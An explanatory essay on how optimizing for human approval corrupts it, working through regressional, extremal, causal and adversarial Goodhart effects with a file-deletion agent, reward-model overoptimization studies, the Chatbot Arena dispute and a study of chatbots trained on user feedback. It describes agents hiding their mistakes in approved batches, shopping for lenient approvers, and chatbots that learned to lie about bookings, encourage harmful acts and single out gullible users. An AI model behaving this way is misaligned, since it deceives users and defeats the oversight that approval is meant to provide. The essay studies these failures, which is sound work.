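# How optimizing for human approval corrupts it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects

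## What is a person's yes evidence of, and how can optimization spoil it?

Human approval is a common safeguard on automated systems. A software agent pauses before an irreversible step and waits for a person to click "allow". A company that trains a language model pays people to mark which of two answers they prefer, and adjusts the model toward the answers they pick. Both treat a recorded yes as a sign that the action or answer is acceptable. The sign is useful because people know many things that nobody wrote into the system, such as which files an auditor will ask for in March. It is also fallible, because people say yes for many reasons, and it can be easier for a system to give them one of those reasons than to produce a good action. Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about monetary policy, describes the general form of this failure: a statistical relation breaks down once people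 use it to control outcomes.

### Approval and merit

Suppose a company is running out of storage and uses an AI agent to find and delete old records. Its only rule is that a department head must say yes before it deletes anything. The agent can choose which head to ask and how to word the request. "May I delete 40,000 files that nobody has opened since 2019?" and "May I clear out expired files to free up space for your team?" can describe the same deletion.

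The operations director who wrote the rule is the *principal*, the head who receives the message is the *approver*, and the system that seeks the yes is the *agent*. The principal and approver can be the same person, as when someone tells her assistant to check with her before it sends an email. An *approval signal* is any recorded yes, rating, vote or thumbs-up from a person that a system treats as permission or reward. The director wants to use this signal to judge the *merit* of the deletion, which is how far the head would endorse it if she were informed, in an ordinary state and free to refuse.

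Each of those conditions matters. A head who thinks the files are duplicates, when they are the only copies, has approved a different deletion from the one that follows. If she answers at the end of a nine-hour day, she may not have read past the first line. And if refusing would get her a reputation for holding up the clean-up, her yes may show mainly that she wanted to avoid that reputation.

Nobody can observe merit directly. The director could sit down with the head, go through the files and ask what she really thinks, but that would cost more than the storage. So the director uses the yes as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for merit.

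It also matters whom the approver speaks for. When a person agrees to something that concerns only herself, such as deleting her own holiday photos, her yes both reports a judgement and gives a permission that nobody else could give. If she refuses, even for a silly reason, the agent has no permission. A department head who approves a deletion speaks for other people, including the customers whose contracts are in the files. Her yes may satisfy the company's rule, but it cannot make the loss acceptable to the customers. Merit concerns what the head herself would endorse, so even a yes that tracked merit perfectly would not show whether she judges well on other people's behalf.

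Optimization therefore does different damage in the two cases. If an agent gets someone's consent by misleading her about what it will delete, she has arguably not consented at all. If it misleads a manager into signing off, the approval still formally satisfies the rule, but the people who relied on the manager's judgement have lost a protection without seeing the request.

### How much a yes should move belief

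A simple model makes the distance between approval and merit exact. Suppose that the head says yes when

$$m + \ell + e > 0.$$

Here $m$ is the merit of the request, on a scale where zero means she would be indifferent on reflection. Her *leniency*, $\ell$, is a stable tendency to say yes beyond what merit warrants. The term $e$ is an error that varies from one request to the next, such as one caused by a misread line or a ringing phone. A head with no leniency who never erred would say yes exactly when merit was positive. Real heads are lenient and make errors, and the director sees only their answers.

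How far the answer should move her belief depends on the *evidential weight* of a yes, which is the probability of a yes to an acceptable action divided by the probability of a yes to an unacceptable one:

$$W = \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{unacceptable})}.$$

By Bayes' rule, a yes multiplies the odds that the action is acceptable by $W$. If $W$ is 1, a yes leaves the odds unchanged.

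For example, suppose that acceptable requests ($m = 1$) and unacceptable ones ($m = -1$) are equally common. Suppose also that the head has a leniency of 0.5 and that her error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. She then approves 93% of the acceptable requests and 31% of the unacceptable ones, so $W$ is about 3. The director starts with odds of 1 to 1, and a yes should raise them to 3 to 1, which is a 75% chance that the deletion is acceptable.

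Smoother wording or a switch to a more lenient head could add the same constant to the left-hand side of the inequality for good and bad requests.

| Push | Yes to acceptable requests | Yes to unacceptable requests | Evidential weight | Chance that an approved request is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 1 | 99% | 69% | 1.4 | 59% |
| 2 | almost 100% | 93% | 1.07 | 52% |

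The overall approval rate climbs from 62% in the top row to 97% in the bottom one. On a dashboard that would look like an agent getting better at its job, when the main change is that unacceptable deletions now go through three times as often. (A refusal becomes *stronger* evidence along the way, since almost no good request meets with one any more, but the head now refuses only about 3 requests in 100.)

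A uniform push cannot bring the weight below 1 in this model, but an uneven one can. If the agent leaves the acceptable requests plain and adds a push of 2 to only the unacceptable ones, the head approves 93% of each kind, so $W$ is exactly 1 and her yes gives no evidence about whether a request is acceptable. If the agent pushes the unacceptable requests any harder, a yes should make the director more suspicious than she was before she asked.

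The evidential weight of the head's yes therefore depends both on her and on how requests reach her. A company that measured a weight of 3 when clerks filled in a standard form has learned little about the weight of her yes once an optimizing agent makes the requests.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

*Goodhart's law* (2018) is the British economist Charles Goodhart's first-person account of how the phrase arose. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set monetary targets. Each bank tended to choose the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relation to nominal incomes, and so to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked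 that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it as a throwaway joke, based on some limited observation but no deeper analysis.

Others took it seriously and generalized it. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, according to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open scholarship glossary.

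Goodhart's account also includes the motives of the authorities who set the target, which the slogans leave out. The people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, but the authorities want to show success and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The operations director is in a similar position if her own superiors count approved deletions.

The slogans leave out why the relation breaks. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separated four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave them simple models. The 2018 paper defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimization makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. Garrabrant's running example uses height as a proxy for basketball ability, and it carries over to approval quite well.

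*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error in the proxy. If the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, cases with lucky noise will be overrepresented among the top scores. Height helps in basketball, but Garrabrant notes that the best player stood only 6′3″, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. An agent that submits whichever request is most likely to get a yes will tend to submit requests whose faults the head overlooks.

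In *extremal Goodhart*, optimization reaches conditions in which the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. Someone may have inferred too simple a relation from a narrow range of cases, or the relation may really change past some point, as when the wind is too strong for a gauge to measure. Similarly, a head who judges ten requests a day with care may approve the two-hundredth without reading it.

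*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone acts on the proxy, or on something between the goal and the proxy, and so raises the proxy without raising the goal. Basketball players tend to be tall, but practising basketball doesn't make anyone taller. Similarly, if the agent convinces the head that nobody needs the records, she says yes, but convincing her doesn't change whether anyone needs them.

*Adversarial Goodhart* requires an agent with other goals, which exploits the fact that somebody uses the proxy to decide. Aspiring professionals may lie about their height. An agent that has an earlier mistake to hide can slip the log files that document it into a batch of dull duplicates that the heads always approve. (How different an agent's goals must be before it counts as an adversary is less clear than the height example suggests.)

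Garrabrant points out that if only the regressional effect is at work, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice in expectation, though it will tend to fall short of its score. Under the other three effects, a higher score may go with a worse outcome, so choosing the top-scoring option can fail badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that as optimization increases, the regressional effect tends to appear first, followed in turn by the causal, extremal and adversarial effects. They offer this only as a rough ordering, but if it holds, a company that pilots its deletion agent for a month and finds the approvals only mildly over-optimistic has little reason to expect the same from a stronger agent.

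The taxonomy sorts cases of Goodhart's law but doesn't provide a theory of when the law applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits it with separating the cases but not with fully formalizing the problem. The paper also cites more general work in which whether the law holds depends on how thick the tail of the goal's distribution is compared with the tail of the discrepancy between goal and proxy. This comparison determines whether very high proxy scores come mostly from very good cases or from very large errors.

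### Selection and intervention

The four mechanisms can also be compared by whether they involve choosing among cases that already exist (*selection*) or acting to change a case (*intervention*). In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic set-up, a regulator fixes a threshold and permits every state of the world whose proxy value reaches it. This is pure selection because it changes which states are permitted but not the states themselves. Selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, while causal effects require someone to intervene and change a variable in the system.

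Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the effect disappears when one samples a world in which the proxy happens to be high, instead of making it high. Suppose the agent looks through a hundred batches of old records and submits the ten that the heads are most likely to approve. Some of those ten will be likely to pass because nobody needs the files, so the approvals keep part of their link with merit. If the agent instead picks ten batches at random and adds the false sentence "Legal has no objection" to each request, approvals rise for a reason unrelated to the batches.

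Choosing the wording of a request involves both selection and intervention. An agent that writes twenty drafts and sends the best one has selected among them, but the draft it sends then affects the head's beliefs. If that draft wins just because it is the clearest, the head ends up better informed and her yes may be stronger evidence. If it wins because it mentions free space and leaves out the contracts, the agent has used selection to find an effective intervention. To tell these cases apart, one has to look at how the wording changed the head's understanding of the deletion, because the number of drafts can be the same in both.

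### Asking at run time and training on approval

An agent can optimize for approval at run time, while it decides how to ask. It might predict a head's reaction to each draft, or tally which head says yes most readily and send requests there. In both cases the agent is searching over the options available to it, and a careful log would record the rejected drafts and the tally.

The optimization can also happen earlier, in training. A model trained with rewards for yeses may produce the version that gets a yes on its first attempt, leaving no discarded drafts to find. If the director limits the agent to one draft per request, she stops the search at run time but doesn't change the habit it learned in training.

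The main method for training models on approval is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how people would rate an output. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually restrain this last step because the reward signal is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective".

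The standard account of how a rater chooses has much the same form as the head's decision. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(R_i - R_j)/\beta\right)},$$

where $R$ is the worth of an answer and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. This is the probability that $R_i - R_j$ plus a random error exceeds zero. Leniency drops out, because a rater who must pick one of two answers cannot say yes to both. A lasting taste for, say, long answers does not drop out. It enters every comparison in the same direction, and a reward model trained on those comparisons will learn it as if it were part of the answer's worth.

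Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimization against a reward model continues for a long time. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized against the proxies using reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. With both methods, the proxy's score kept rising, while the score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because they judged their models too weak for such strategies, and they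 warned against extrapolating to stronger ones.

More ratings help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is a limit on how far training may move the model being trained from its starting point. When $K$ is not the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the achievable gain by only about 40% under that formula. The formula also implies that $K$ should grow in step with $\log M$. Developers who raise $K$ more slowly forgo some improvement, and those who raise it faster risk training the model on the reward model's mistakes.

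In both studies a large reward model stands in for the person, and its ratings are treated as the truth. The studies therefore measure loss as the gap between the proxy and the ratings, and don't measure the gap between the ratings and merit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work, because labellers may choose options that only appear to match their intent. Their example comes from earlier research on learning from human feedback, in which a robotic hand learned to make human judges think it was grasping a ball when it was not. A reward model that predicted those judges' ratings perfectly would have rewarded the hand every time it did this.

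## What happens when an agent picks the request most likely to be approved?

Suppose that the storage agent deals with only one department head, so it cannot look for a more lenient one. Her leniency then adds the same amount to her rating of every request and does not change their order. Suppose also that the agent cannot change what she knows or how tired she is. It can only predict how favourably she would view each possible deletion in a pool, then submit the one with the highest prediction. Each request reads exactly as it would if it had been picked at random.

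### The best of a hundred requests

Let the approval score of a request be

$$s = m + e,$$

which is its merit plus the head's error, with leniency set to zero. The error that matters here is the part the agent can predict from the request itself. If the head tends to underrate folders with technical names, the agent can find such folders, but it cannot select for a phone that will ring while she is reading.

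Suppose merit and error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score in a pool of 100 requests averages about 3.55.

How much of that is merit? For normal variables, the expected merit of a request with score $s$ is

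$$E[m \mid s] = \mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average merit in the pool, $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of merit and error, and the errors average zero. Here the fraction is one half. The top request therefore has an expected merit of about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

Expected merit rises with the score, so the top request is still the best choice. Its chance of being unacceptable ($m < 0$) is 1 in 101, against 1 in 2 for a request drawn at random. An agent that could see merit directly would get 2.51 on average, so the noise reduces the possible gain by about 30%. Taking the score at face value would be a mistake, because the deletion's expected merit is only about half its score of 3.55. If the head's errors had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the top score would rise to 5.61, but the expected merit of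 that request would drop to 1.12.

A longer search raises both parts. With 10,000 requests to choose from, the top score averages 5.45, and the request with that score has an expected merit of 2.72. Going from 100 requests to 10,000 adds less than one point of expected merit.

The overstatement causes real harm when the whole pool is poor. Suppose earlier clean-ups have used up the easy deletions, leaving requests with an average merit of −2. The top score out of 100 now averages 1.55, and the head, who approves anything above zero, approves the top request more than 99.9% of the time. But its expected merit is −0.23, and about six in ten of these approved deletions are unacceptable. The top request is still the best of the hundred, but the agent should have submitted none of them. If the director knew the scores and the make-up of the pool, she could apply the formula and insist on a score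 above 2, but she can't learn either from an approval alone.

### Thin and heavy tails

The even split between merit and error depends on the normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Wealth, for example, is heavy-tailed. If two strangers have a billion dollars between them, it is much more likely that one has nearly all of it than that each has half.

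A crude version shows what such errors do to selection. Suppose that one request in a thousand has a misleading folder name that adds 10 to its score, whatever its merit. In a pool of 100 the agent will probably not meet one, and the expected merit of its choice falls only from 1.77 to about 1.6. In a pool of 1,000 it probably will, and the expected merit is just under 1, compared with 2.29 if there were no misleading names. The agent has searched ten times as hard and found a worse deletion. (In a pool of 10,000 there are about ten such requests to choose among, so merit recovers slightly. If errors had no maximum size, there could always be a larger one further out.)

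El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked out several versions of this problem in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and ask what happens to the goal as they keep a smaller and smaller fraction of cases, those with the highest measure. The table puts their results in terms of merit and error. In a *power law*, doubling the size of an error divides its probability by a fixed factor.

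| Merit | Error | Average merit as selection gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of merit | Keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential, independent of merit | Rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law, independent of merit | Rises, then falls back to the pool's average |
| Power law with the heavier tail | Power law with the lighter tail, independent of merit | Keeps rising, and the score becomes a better guide |
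| No lower limit | Heavier tails for worse requests | Can fall without limit |

The first three rows differ in what happens when the agent raises the bar for requests. With normal errors, a higher bar removes a larger share of the bad requests than of the good ones, because bad requests need bigger errors to clear it and bigger errors become rare very quickly. With exponential errors, once the bar is high enough, raising it removes the same share of good and bad requests, so further selection doesn't help. With power-law errors, good requests lose their advantage as the bar rises. To clear a bar of 100, a request of merit 1 needs an error of 99 and a request of merit 0 needs an error of 100, and these errors are almost equally likely.

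El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the error follows a power law and merit is bounded, keeping less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The threshold is very sensitive to the distribution of merit, though. In an example where merit also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, the harm appears only when selection reaches about one case in four million.

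*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) finds a similar dividing line for reward models, under slightly different conditions. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality returns to its level before selection as the required score rises. If the error's tail is thin enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit. The paper is mainly about a penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point, but these two results are for selection by a score threshold alone. Kwa et al. suggest that this could represent an agent that takes any action scoring above the threshold, which is close to what an agent does when it needs only approval.

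### When the error depends on merit

An approver's errors are probably not independent of the request's quality. An approver can overlook a serious fault only if the request has one, so the largest overestimates will tend to be of bad requests.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, shown in the last row of the table, the errors have an average of zero and the same variance at every level of merit. They differ only in the tail, which is heavier for worse requests. As selection gets stricter, the expected merit of the selected requests falls without limit. A company would not detect this problem by checking the average and spread of the head's errors, even if it checked good and bad requests separately.

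Dependence between the goal and the error doesn't always do harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* considers a case where the two are jointly normal and correlated, and the goal varies more than the error. Harder selection still raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between goal and measure among the selected cases falls to zero. The paper calls this pattern benign. In its second example, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small, and harder selection lowers the expected goal to its minimum. The expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of the pattern under independence, because in this example a lighter tail ties very large errors more closely to very low values of the goal.

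Thin tails are not enough to prevent a fall either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. The judge makes no error on very good or very bad cases, but on those with quality between −1 and 1 her errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The average quality of cases scoring above 1 is about 0.74, while for cases scoring above 4 it is only about 0.32. Almost every score that high comes from a middling case with a large error. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit under extreme selection as 0. It is actually 1, because the highest scores favour the top of the middling range, but in either case quality stops growing.)

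### The rise and fall in reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of a curve that turns down. They used GPT-3-era models, so their results are now useful mainly for the method and the shapes of the curves. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" model stood in for a human and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90% of these labels and tested them on the rest.

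They measured the amount of optimization by the distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the optimized model and those of the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The distance therefore grows very slowly with $n$, from 1.9 for the best of 100 answers to 3.2 for the best of 60,000. The fitted curves for the gold score were

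$$R_{\text{bo}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. The first is a parabola, which peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose its form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it on a run up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the far end of the curve was a genuine prediction. Reinforcement learning needed much more distance than best-of-$n$ to produce either the rise or the fall. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

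The simple model cannot produce these curves. With independent normal errors, the regression formula makes expected merit a straight line in the score, with a slope between 0 and 1. As the proxy score rises, the gold score should therefore fall further behind it but keep rising, without ever reaching a peak. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or another Goodhart effect was present.

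They matched the two parameters to different effects. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so they attributed the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ to the regressional effect. They attributed the $\beta$ term, which bends the curve down, mostly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They thought causal Goodhart would look much like the regressional kind in this set-up. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, which fits the idea that they held up better outside their training data.

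Kwa and colleagues later tested whether heavy tails could explain the fall instead. They examined two openly available reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used these models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked mostly thin-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for sequences with extreme rewards also found little.

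If the errors were thin-tailed and independent of quality, the theory would predict no fall. Kwa and colleagues therefore think Gao's curves probably fall because the errors depend on quality, with the answers that a proxy overrates most also tending to be bad. This is compatible with the extremal explanation, since a strange answer far from the training data could easily be both bad and overrated. But the evidence is indirect. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find heavy tails in these models, or that Gao's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

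### Picking the best score from human votes

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, is about selecting models using real human votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn these votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private variants of a model on the leaderboard and published only one. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including the leaderboard for vision models. Google tested 10. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

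Their statistical argument is the regression calculation with votes in place of a department head. Only a finite number of people vote on each variant, so its score is partly luck, and the highest of several scores will on average be too high. To show this on the live site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Aya-Vision-8B model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

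LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain fades as new people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues had reported a much larger gain from a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena objected, rightly it seems, that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the variants' scores vary. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference between them is ordinary noise.

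This last point doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that picks its highest-scoring variant is selecting for ordinary noise. The intervals extend about 20 points either side of each score. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 *identical* variants would score about 20 points too high on average. With more votes, this excess would shrink towards LMArena's figure. When the variants do differ in quality, some of the gain is real, and LMArena can fairly say that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Simon Willison, a programmer, raised a different objection on his weblog, that the hidden scores of the rejected variants would have helped the public judge how well each company was doing. LMArena's first reply had not addressed this.

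LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Under its policy as updated in April 2026, the operator, now called Arena, marks any score based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Waiting for fresh votes is a good way to correct for luck, because the new voters' errors are independent of the errors that helped a variant get selected. It would not correct for a taste that old and new voters share, so if both groups overrate confident answers, the score will stay inflated.

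### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that regressional Goodhart doesn't belong in the taxonomy because, in the basketball example, height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse among the very tall. On this view, Goodhart's law should cover only failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. A co-author of the 2018 paper answered that the paper had more clearly connected regressional Goodhart to the tendency of correlated variables to reach their extremes in different cases.

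Whether the objection succeeds depends on whether the relation that is supposed to collapse is the correlation between score and merit or the slope. In the pool of normal requests, the correlation is 0.71 overall and only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, which is at least a partial collapse by the 2018 paper's definition. But the slope is the same throughout the pool, with each extra point of score predicting half a point of merit. The correlation falls only because the selected scores are so close together. The post grants that correlations shrink this way but sets the point aside as a technicality.

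So for independent normal errors the objection seems mostly right. Selection doesn't change which choice is best, and anyone who knows the variances can correct the score. But the poor pool of deletions shows why the category is still useful for approval. The head compares each request with a fixed bar, so an overstated score can lead her to approve a request she should refuse, even though the relation between score and merit hasn't changed. It is also hard to know when the mild case applies. The company would need to know how the head errs on the requests she overrates most, and a month of ordinary approvals may contain none of them.

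## What happens when an agent picks who is asked?

Suppose the storage agent now needs approval for a single deletion, and the company's rule lets any one of twenty department heads give it. The agent cannot change the request or the heads, but it can choose whom to ask, much as a child who hears no from one parent goes to the other.

Assume that the files belong to the whole company, and that all twenty heads would endorse the deletion to the same degree if they were fully informed. The merit $m$ is then the same whoever answers, and the request's score with head $i$ is

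$$s_i = m + \ell_i + e_i.$$

Switching from head $i$ to head $j$ changes the score by $(\ell_j - \ell_i) + (e_j - e_i)$. Merit cancels out, so everything the agent gains by switching is leniency or error, whereas about half of what it gained by choosing among requests was merit. (In the regression formula, merit now has a variance of zero, so the slope is zero too.)

### Someone said yes

Take a bad deletion with a merit of −1. Leave out the momentary errors, and let leniency vary across heads with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A head approves if her leniency exceeds 1, which is true of 16% of heads. If the twenty heads are independent, the chance that at least one of them approves is

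$$1 - 0.84^{20} \approx 0.97.$$

For a good deletion with a merit of 1, a single head says yes 84% of the time, and at least one of twenty practically always does. The evidential weight of "someone said yes", when the agent could ask $n$ heads, is therefore

$$W_n = \frac{1 - 0.16^n}{1 - 0.84^n}.$$

The last column below assumes that good and bad deletions are equally common.

| Heads the agent could ask | Someone approves a good deletion | Someone approves a bad deletion | Evidential weight | Chance that an approved deletion is acceptable |
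|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 2 | 97% | 29% | 3.3 | 77% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 58% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 82% | 1.2 | 55% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 97% | 1.03 | 51% |

Each person in the bottom row is as good a judge as the one in the top row. The yes has lost its value as evidence only because the agent had so many chances to get one.

The agent can get this result by asking the heads one after another and stopping at the first yes. It can also learn from past requests who is most lenient and ask only her. Then the log shows one question and one answer, just as it would if the agent had asked a head at random. To interpret the yes correctly, the director needs to know how many people the agent *could* have asked, which the log doesn't record.

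If the agent does ask around, the director can learn a lot from its log of refusals. In this example, a yes from a randomly chosen head multiplies the odds that the deletion is acceptable by 5.3, and a refusal divides them by 5.3. A yes after one refusal therefore leaves the director's estimate at its initial 50%, while a yes after two refusals should lower it to 16%.

Assuming that the heads decide independently favors the agent. Heads in one company share a boss and have probably heard the same complaints about the storage bill. If they share half of the variance in leniency, the chance that someone approves the bad deletion falls from 97% to about 65%, and the weight of a yes rises to about 1.5. But if one head approves everything she receives, the agent needs to ask only her, and the weight is exactly 1 however careful the other nineteen are, unless the company fixes the approver in advance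 or picks one at random.

### The willing and the gullible

This argument assumes that merit is the same for everyone, which isn't true when a yes concerns only the person who gives it. Suppose the agent has to find someone to work on Sunday while the company moves its files. Most of the staff would rather not, but a few would like the extra pay. The shift has more merit for those few, and a considerate manager would look for someone who wants it. Similarly, a seller who advertises a used piano to pianists does not corrupt the buyer's consent.

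An agent that asks whoever is most likely to say yes will still sometimes pick someone who agrees only out of leniency. Suppose the Sunday shift has an average merit of −1, and both merit and leniency vary across twenty employees with a standard deviation of 1. The employee with the highest score will say yes more than 99% of the time. The shift's expected merit for her is about 0.3, so on average the agent picks someone who wants the shift, even though the typical employee doesn't. But in about 35% of cases, it picks someone who, on reflection, would rather have refused.

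The definition of merit suggests a way to separate the two. Someone with no stake in the answer makes the same offer to the agent's picks and to a random sample of the staff, with all the details, a day to think, and an easy way to refuse. If the agent's picks still accept more often, the agent has found people who want the shift, but if the difference disappears, it has found people who are bad at saying no. The result will often be mixed. Suppose the agent's own message gets a yes from 90% of its picks and 30% of the random sample, while the careful offer gets 50% and 20%. The difference falls from 60 points to 30, and the remaining 30 points are due to matching.

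An easier test is to reverse the request. Someone who wants Sunday shifts will turn down a proposal to take her off them, while someone who agrees to whatever the agent suggests will accept both the original proposal and its reverse. A person who doesn't mind either way may also accept both, so this result is a reason to suspect gullibility but doesn't prove it.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

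This distinction matters to a chatbot company that trains its model on users' thumbs-up ratings, which are free, unlike those of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But it has some information about the user it is talking to, so it can learn which users reward which tricks.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would produce this kind of targeting. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and used other language models to simulate users. After each conversation, the simulated user rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up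 and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on them with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers. They repeated the cycle with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

There were four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
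|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and likes encouragement | To encourage it |
| Booking-assistance | The booking tool fails, unseen by the user, who dislikes hearing about errors | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | The user is unsure about a harmful step, such as skipping medication, and has a good experience if she takes it | To leave out the risks, so that she takes it |
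| Political-questions | The user likes agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour could win a positive rating from them. The starting model behaved well except in some action-advice cases, and training could build only on random variation in its replies. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also carried over to related situations, and sometimes to a different setting. For example, a chatbot trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings.

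Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for every user in therapy-talk to be gameable, since many people who seek help would value an uncomfortable truth. They therefore split these users into two groups that rated replies differently. The chatbot could read background notes on each user, much as a commercial assistant can with its memory feature. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

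The researchers then reduced the share of gameable users to 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while responding appropriately to the rest. In one comparison, a user called Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, sent the same message both times, but his notes differed. When they described an independent man, the chatbot praised his courage in facing the harm and offered to help him find the roots of his anger. When they described a gullible one, it blamed his staff and family and advised him to be more dominant.

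### How the chatbot recognized its targets

Because the word "gullible" might make gameable users too easy to identify, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. In one version the only cue was the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suspected that calling a user gullible had made the original model more careful with that user.

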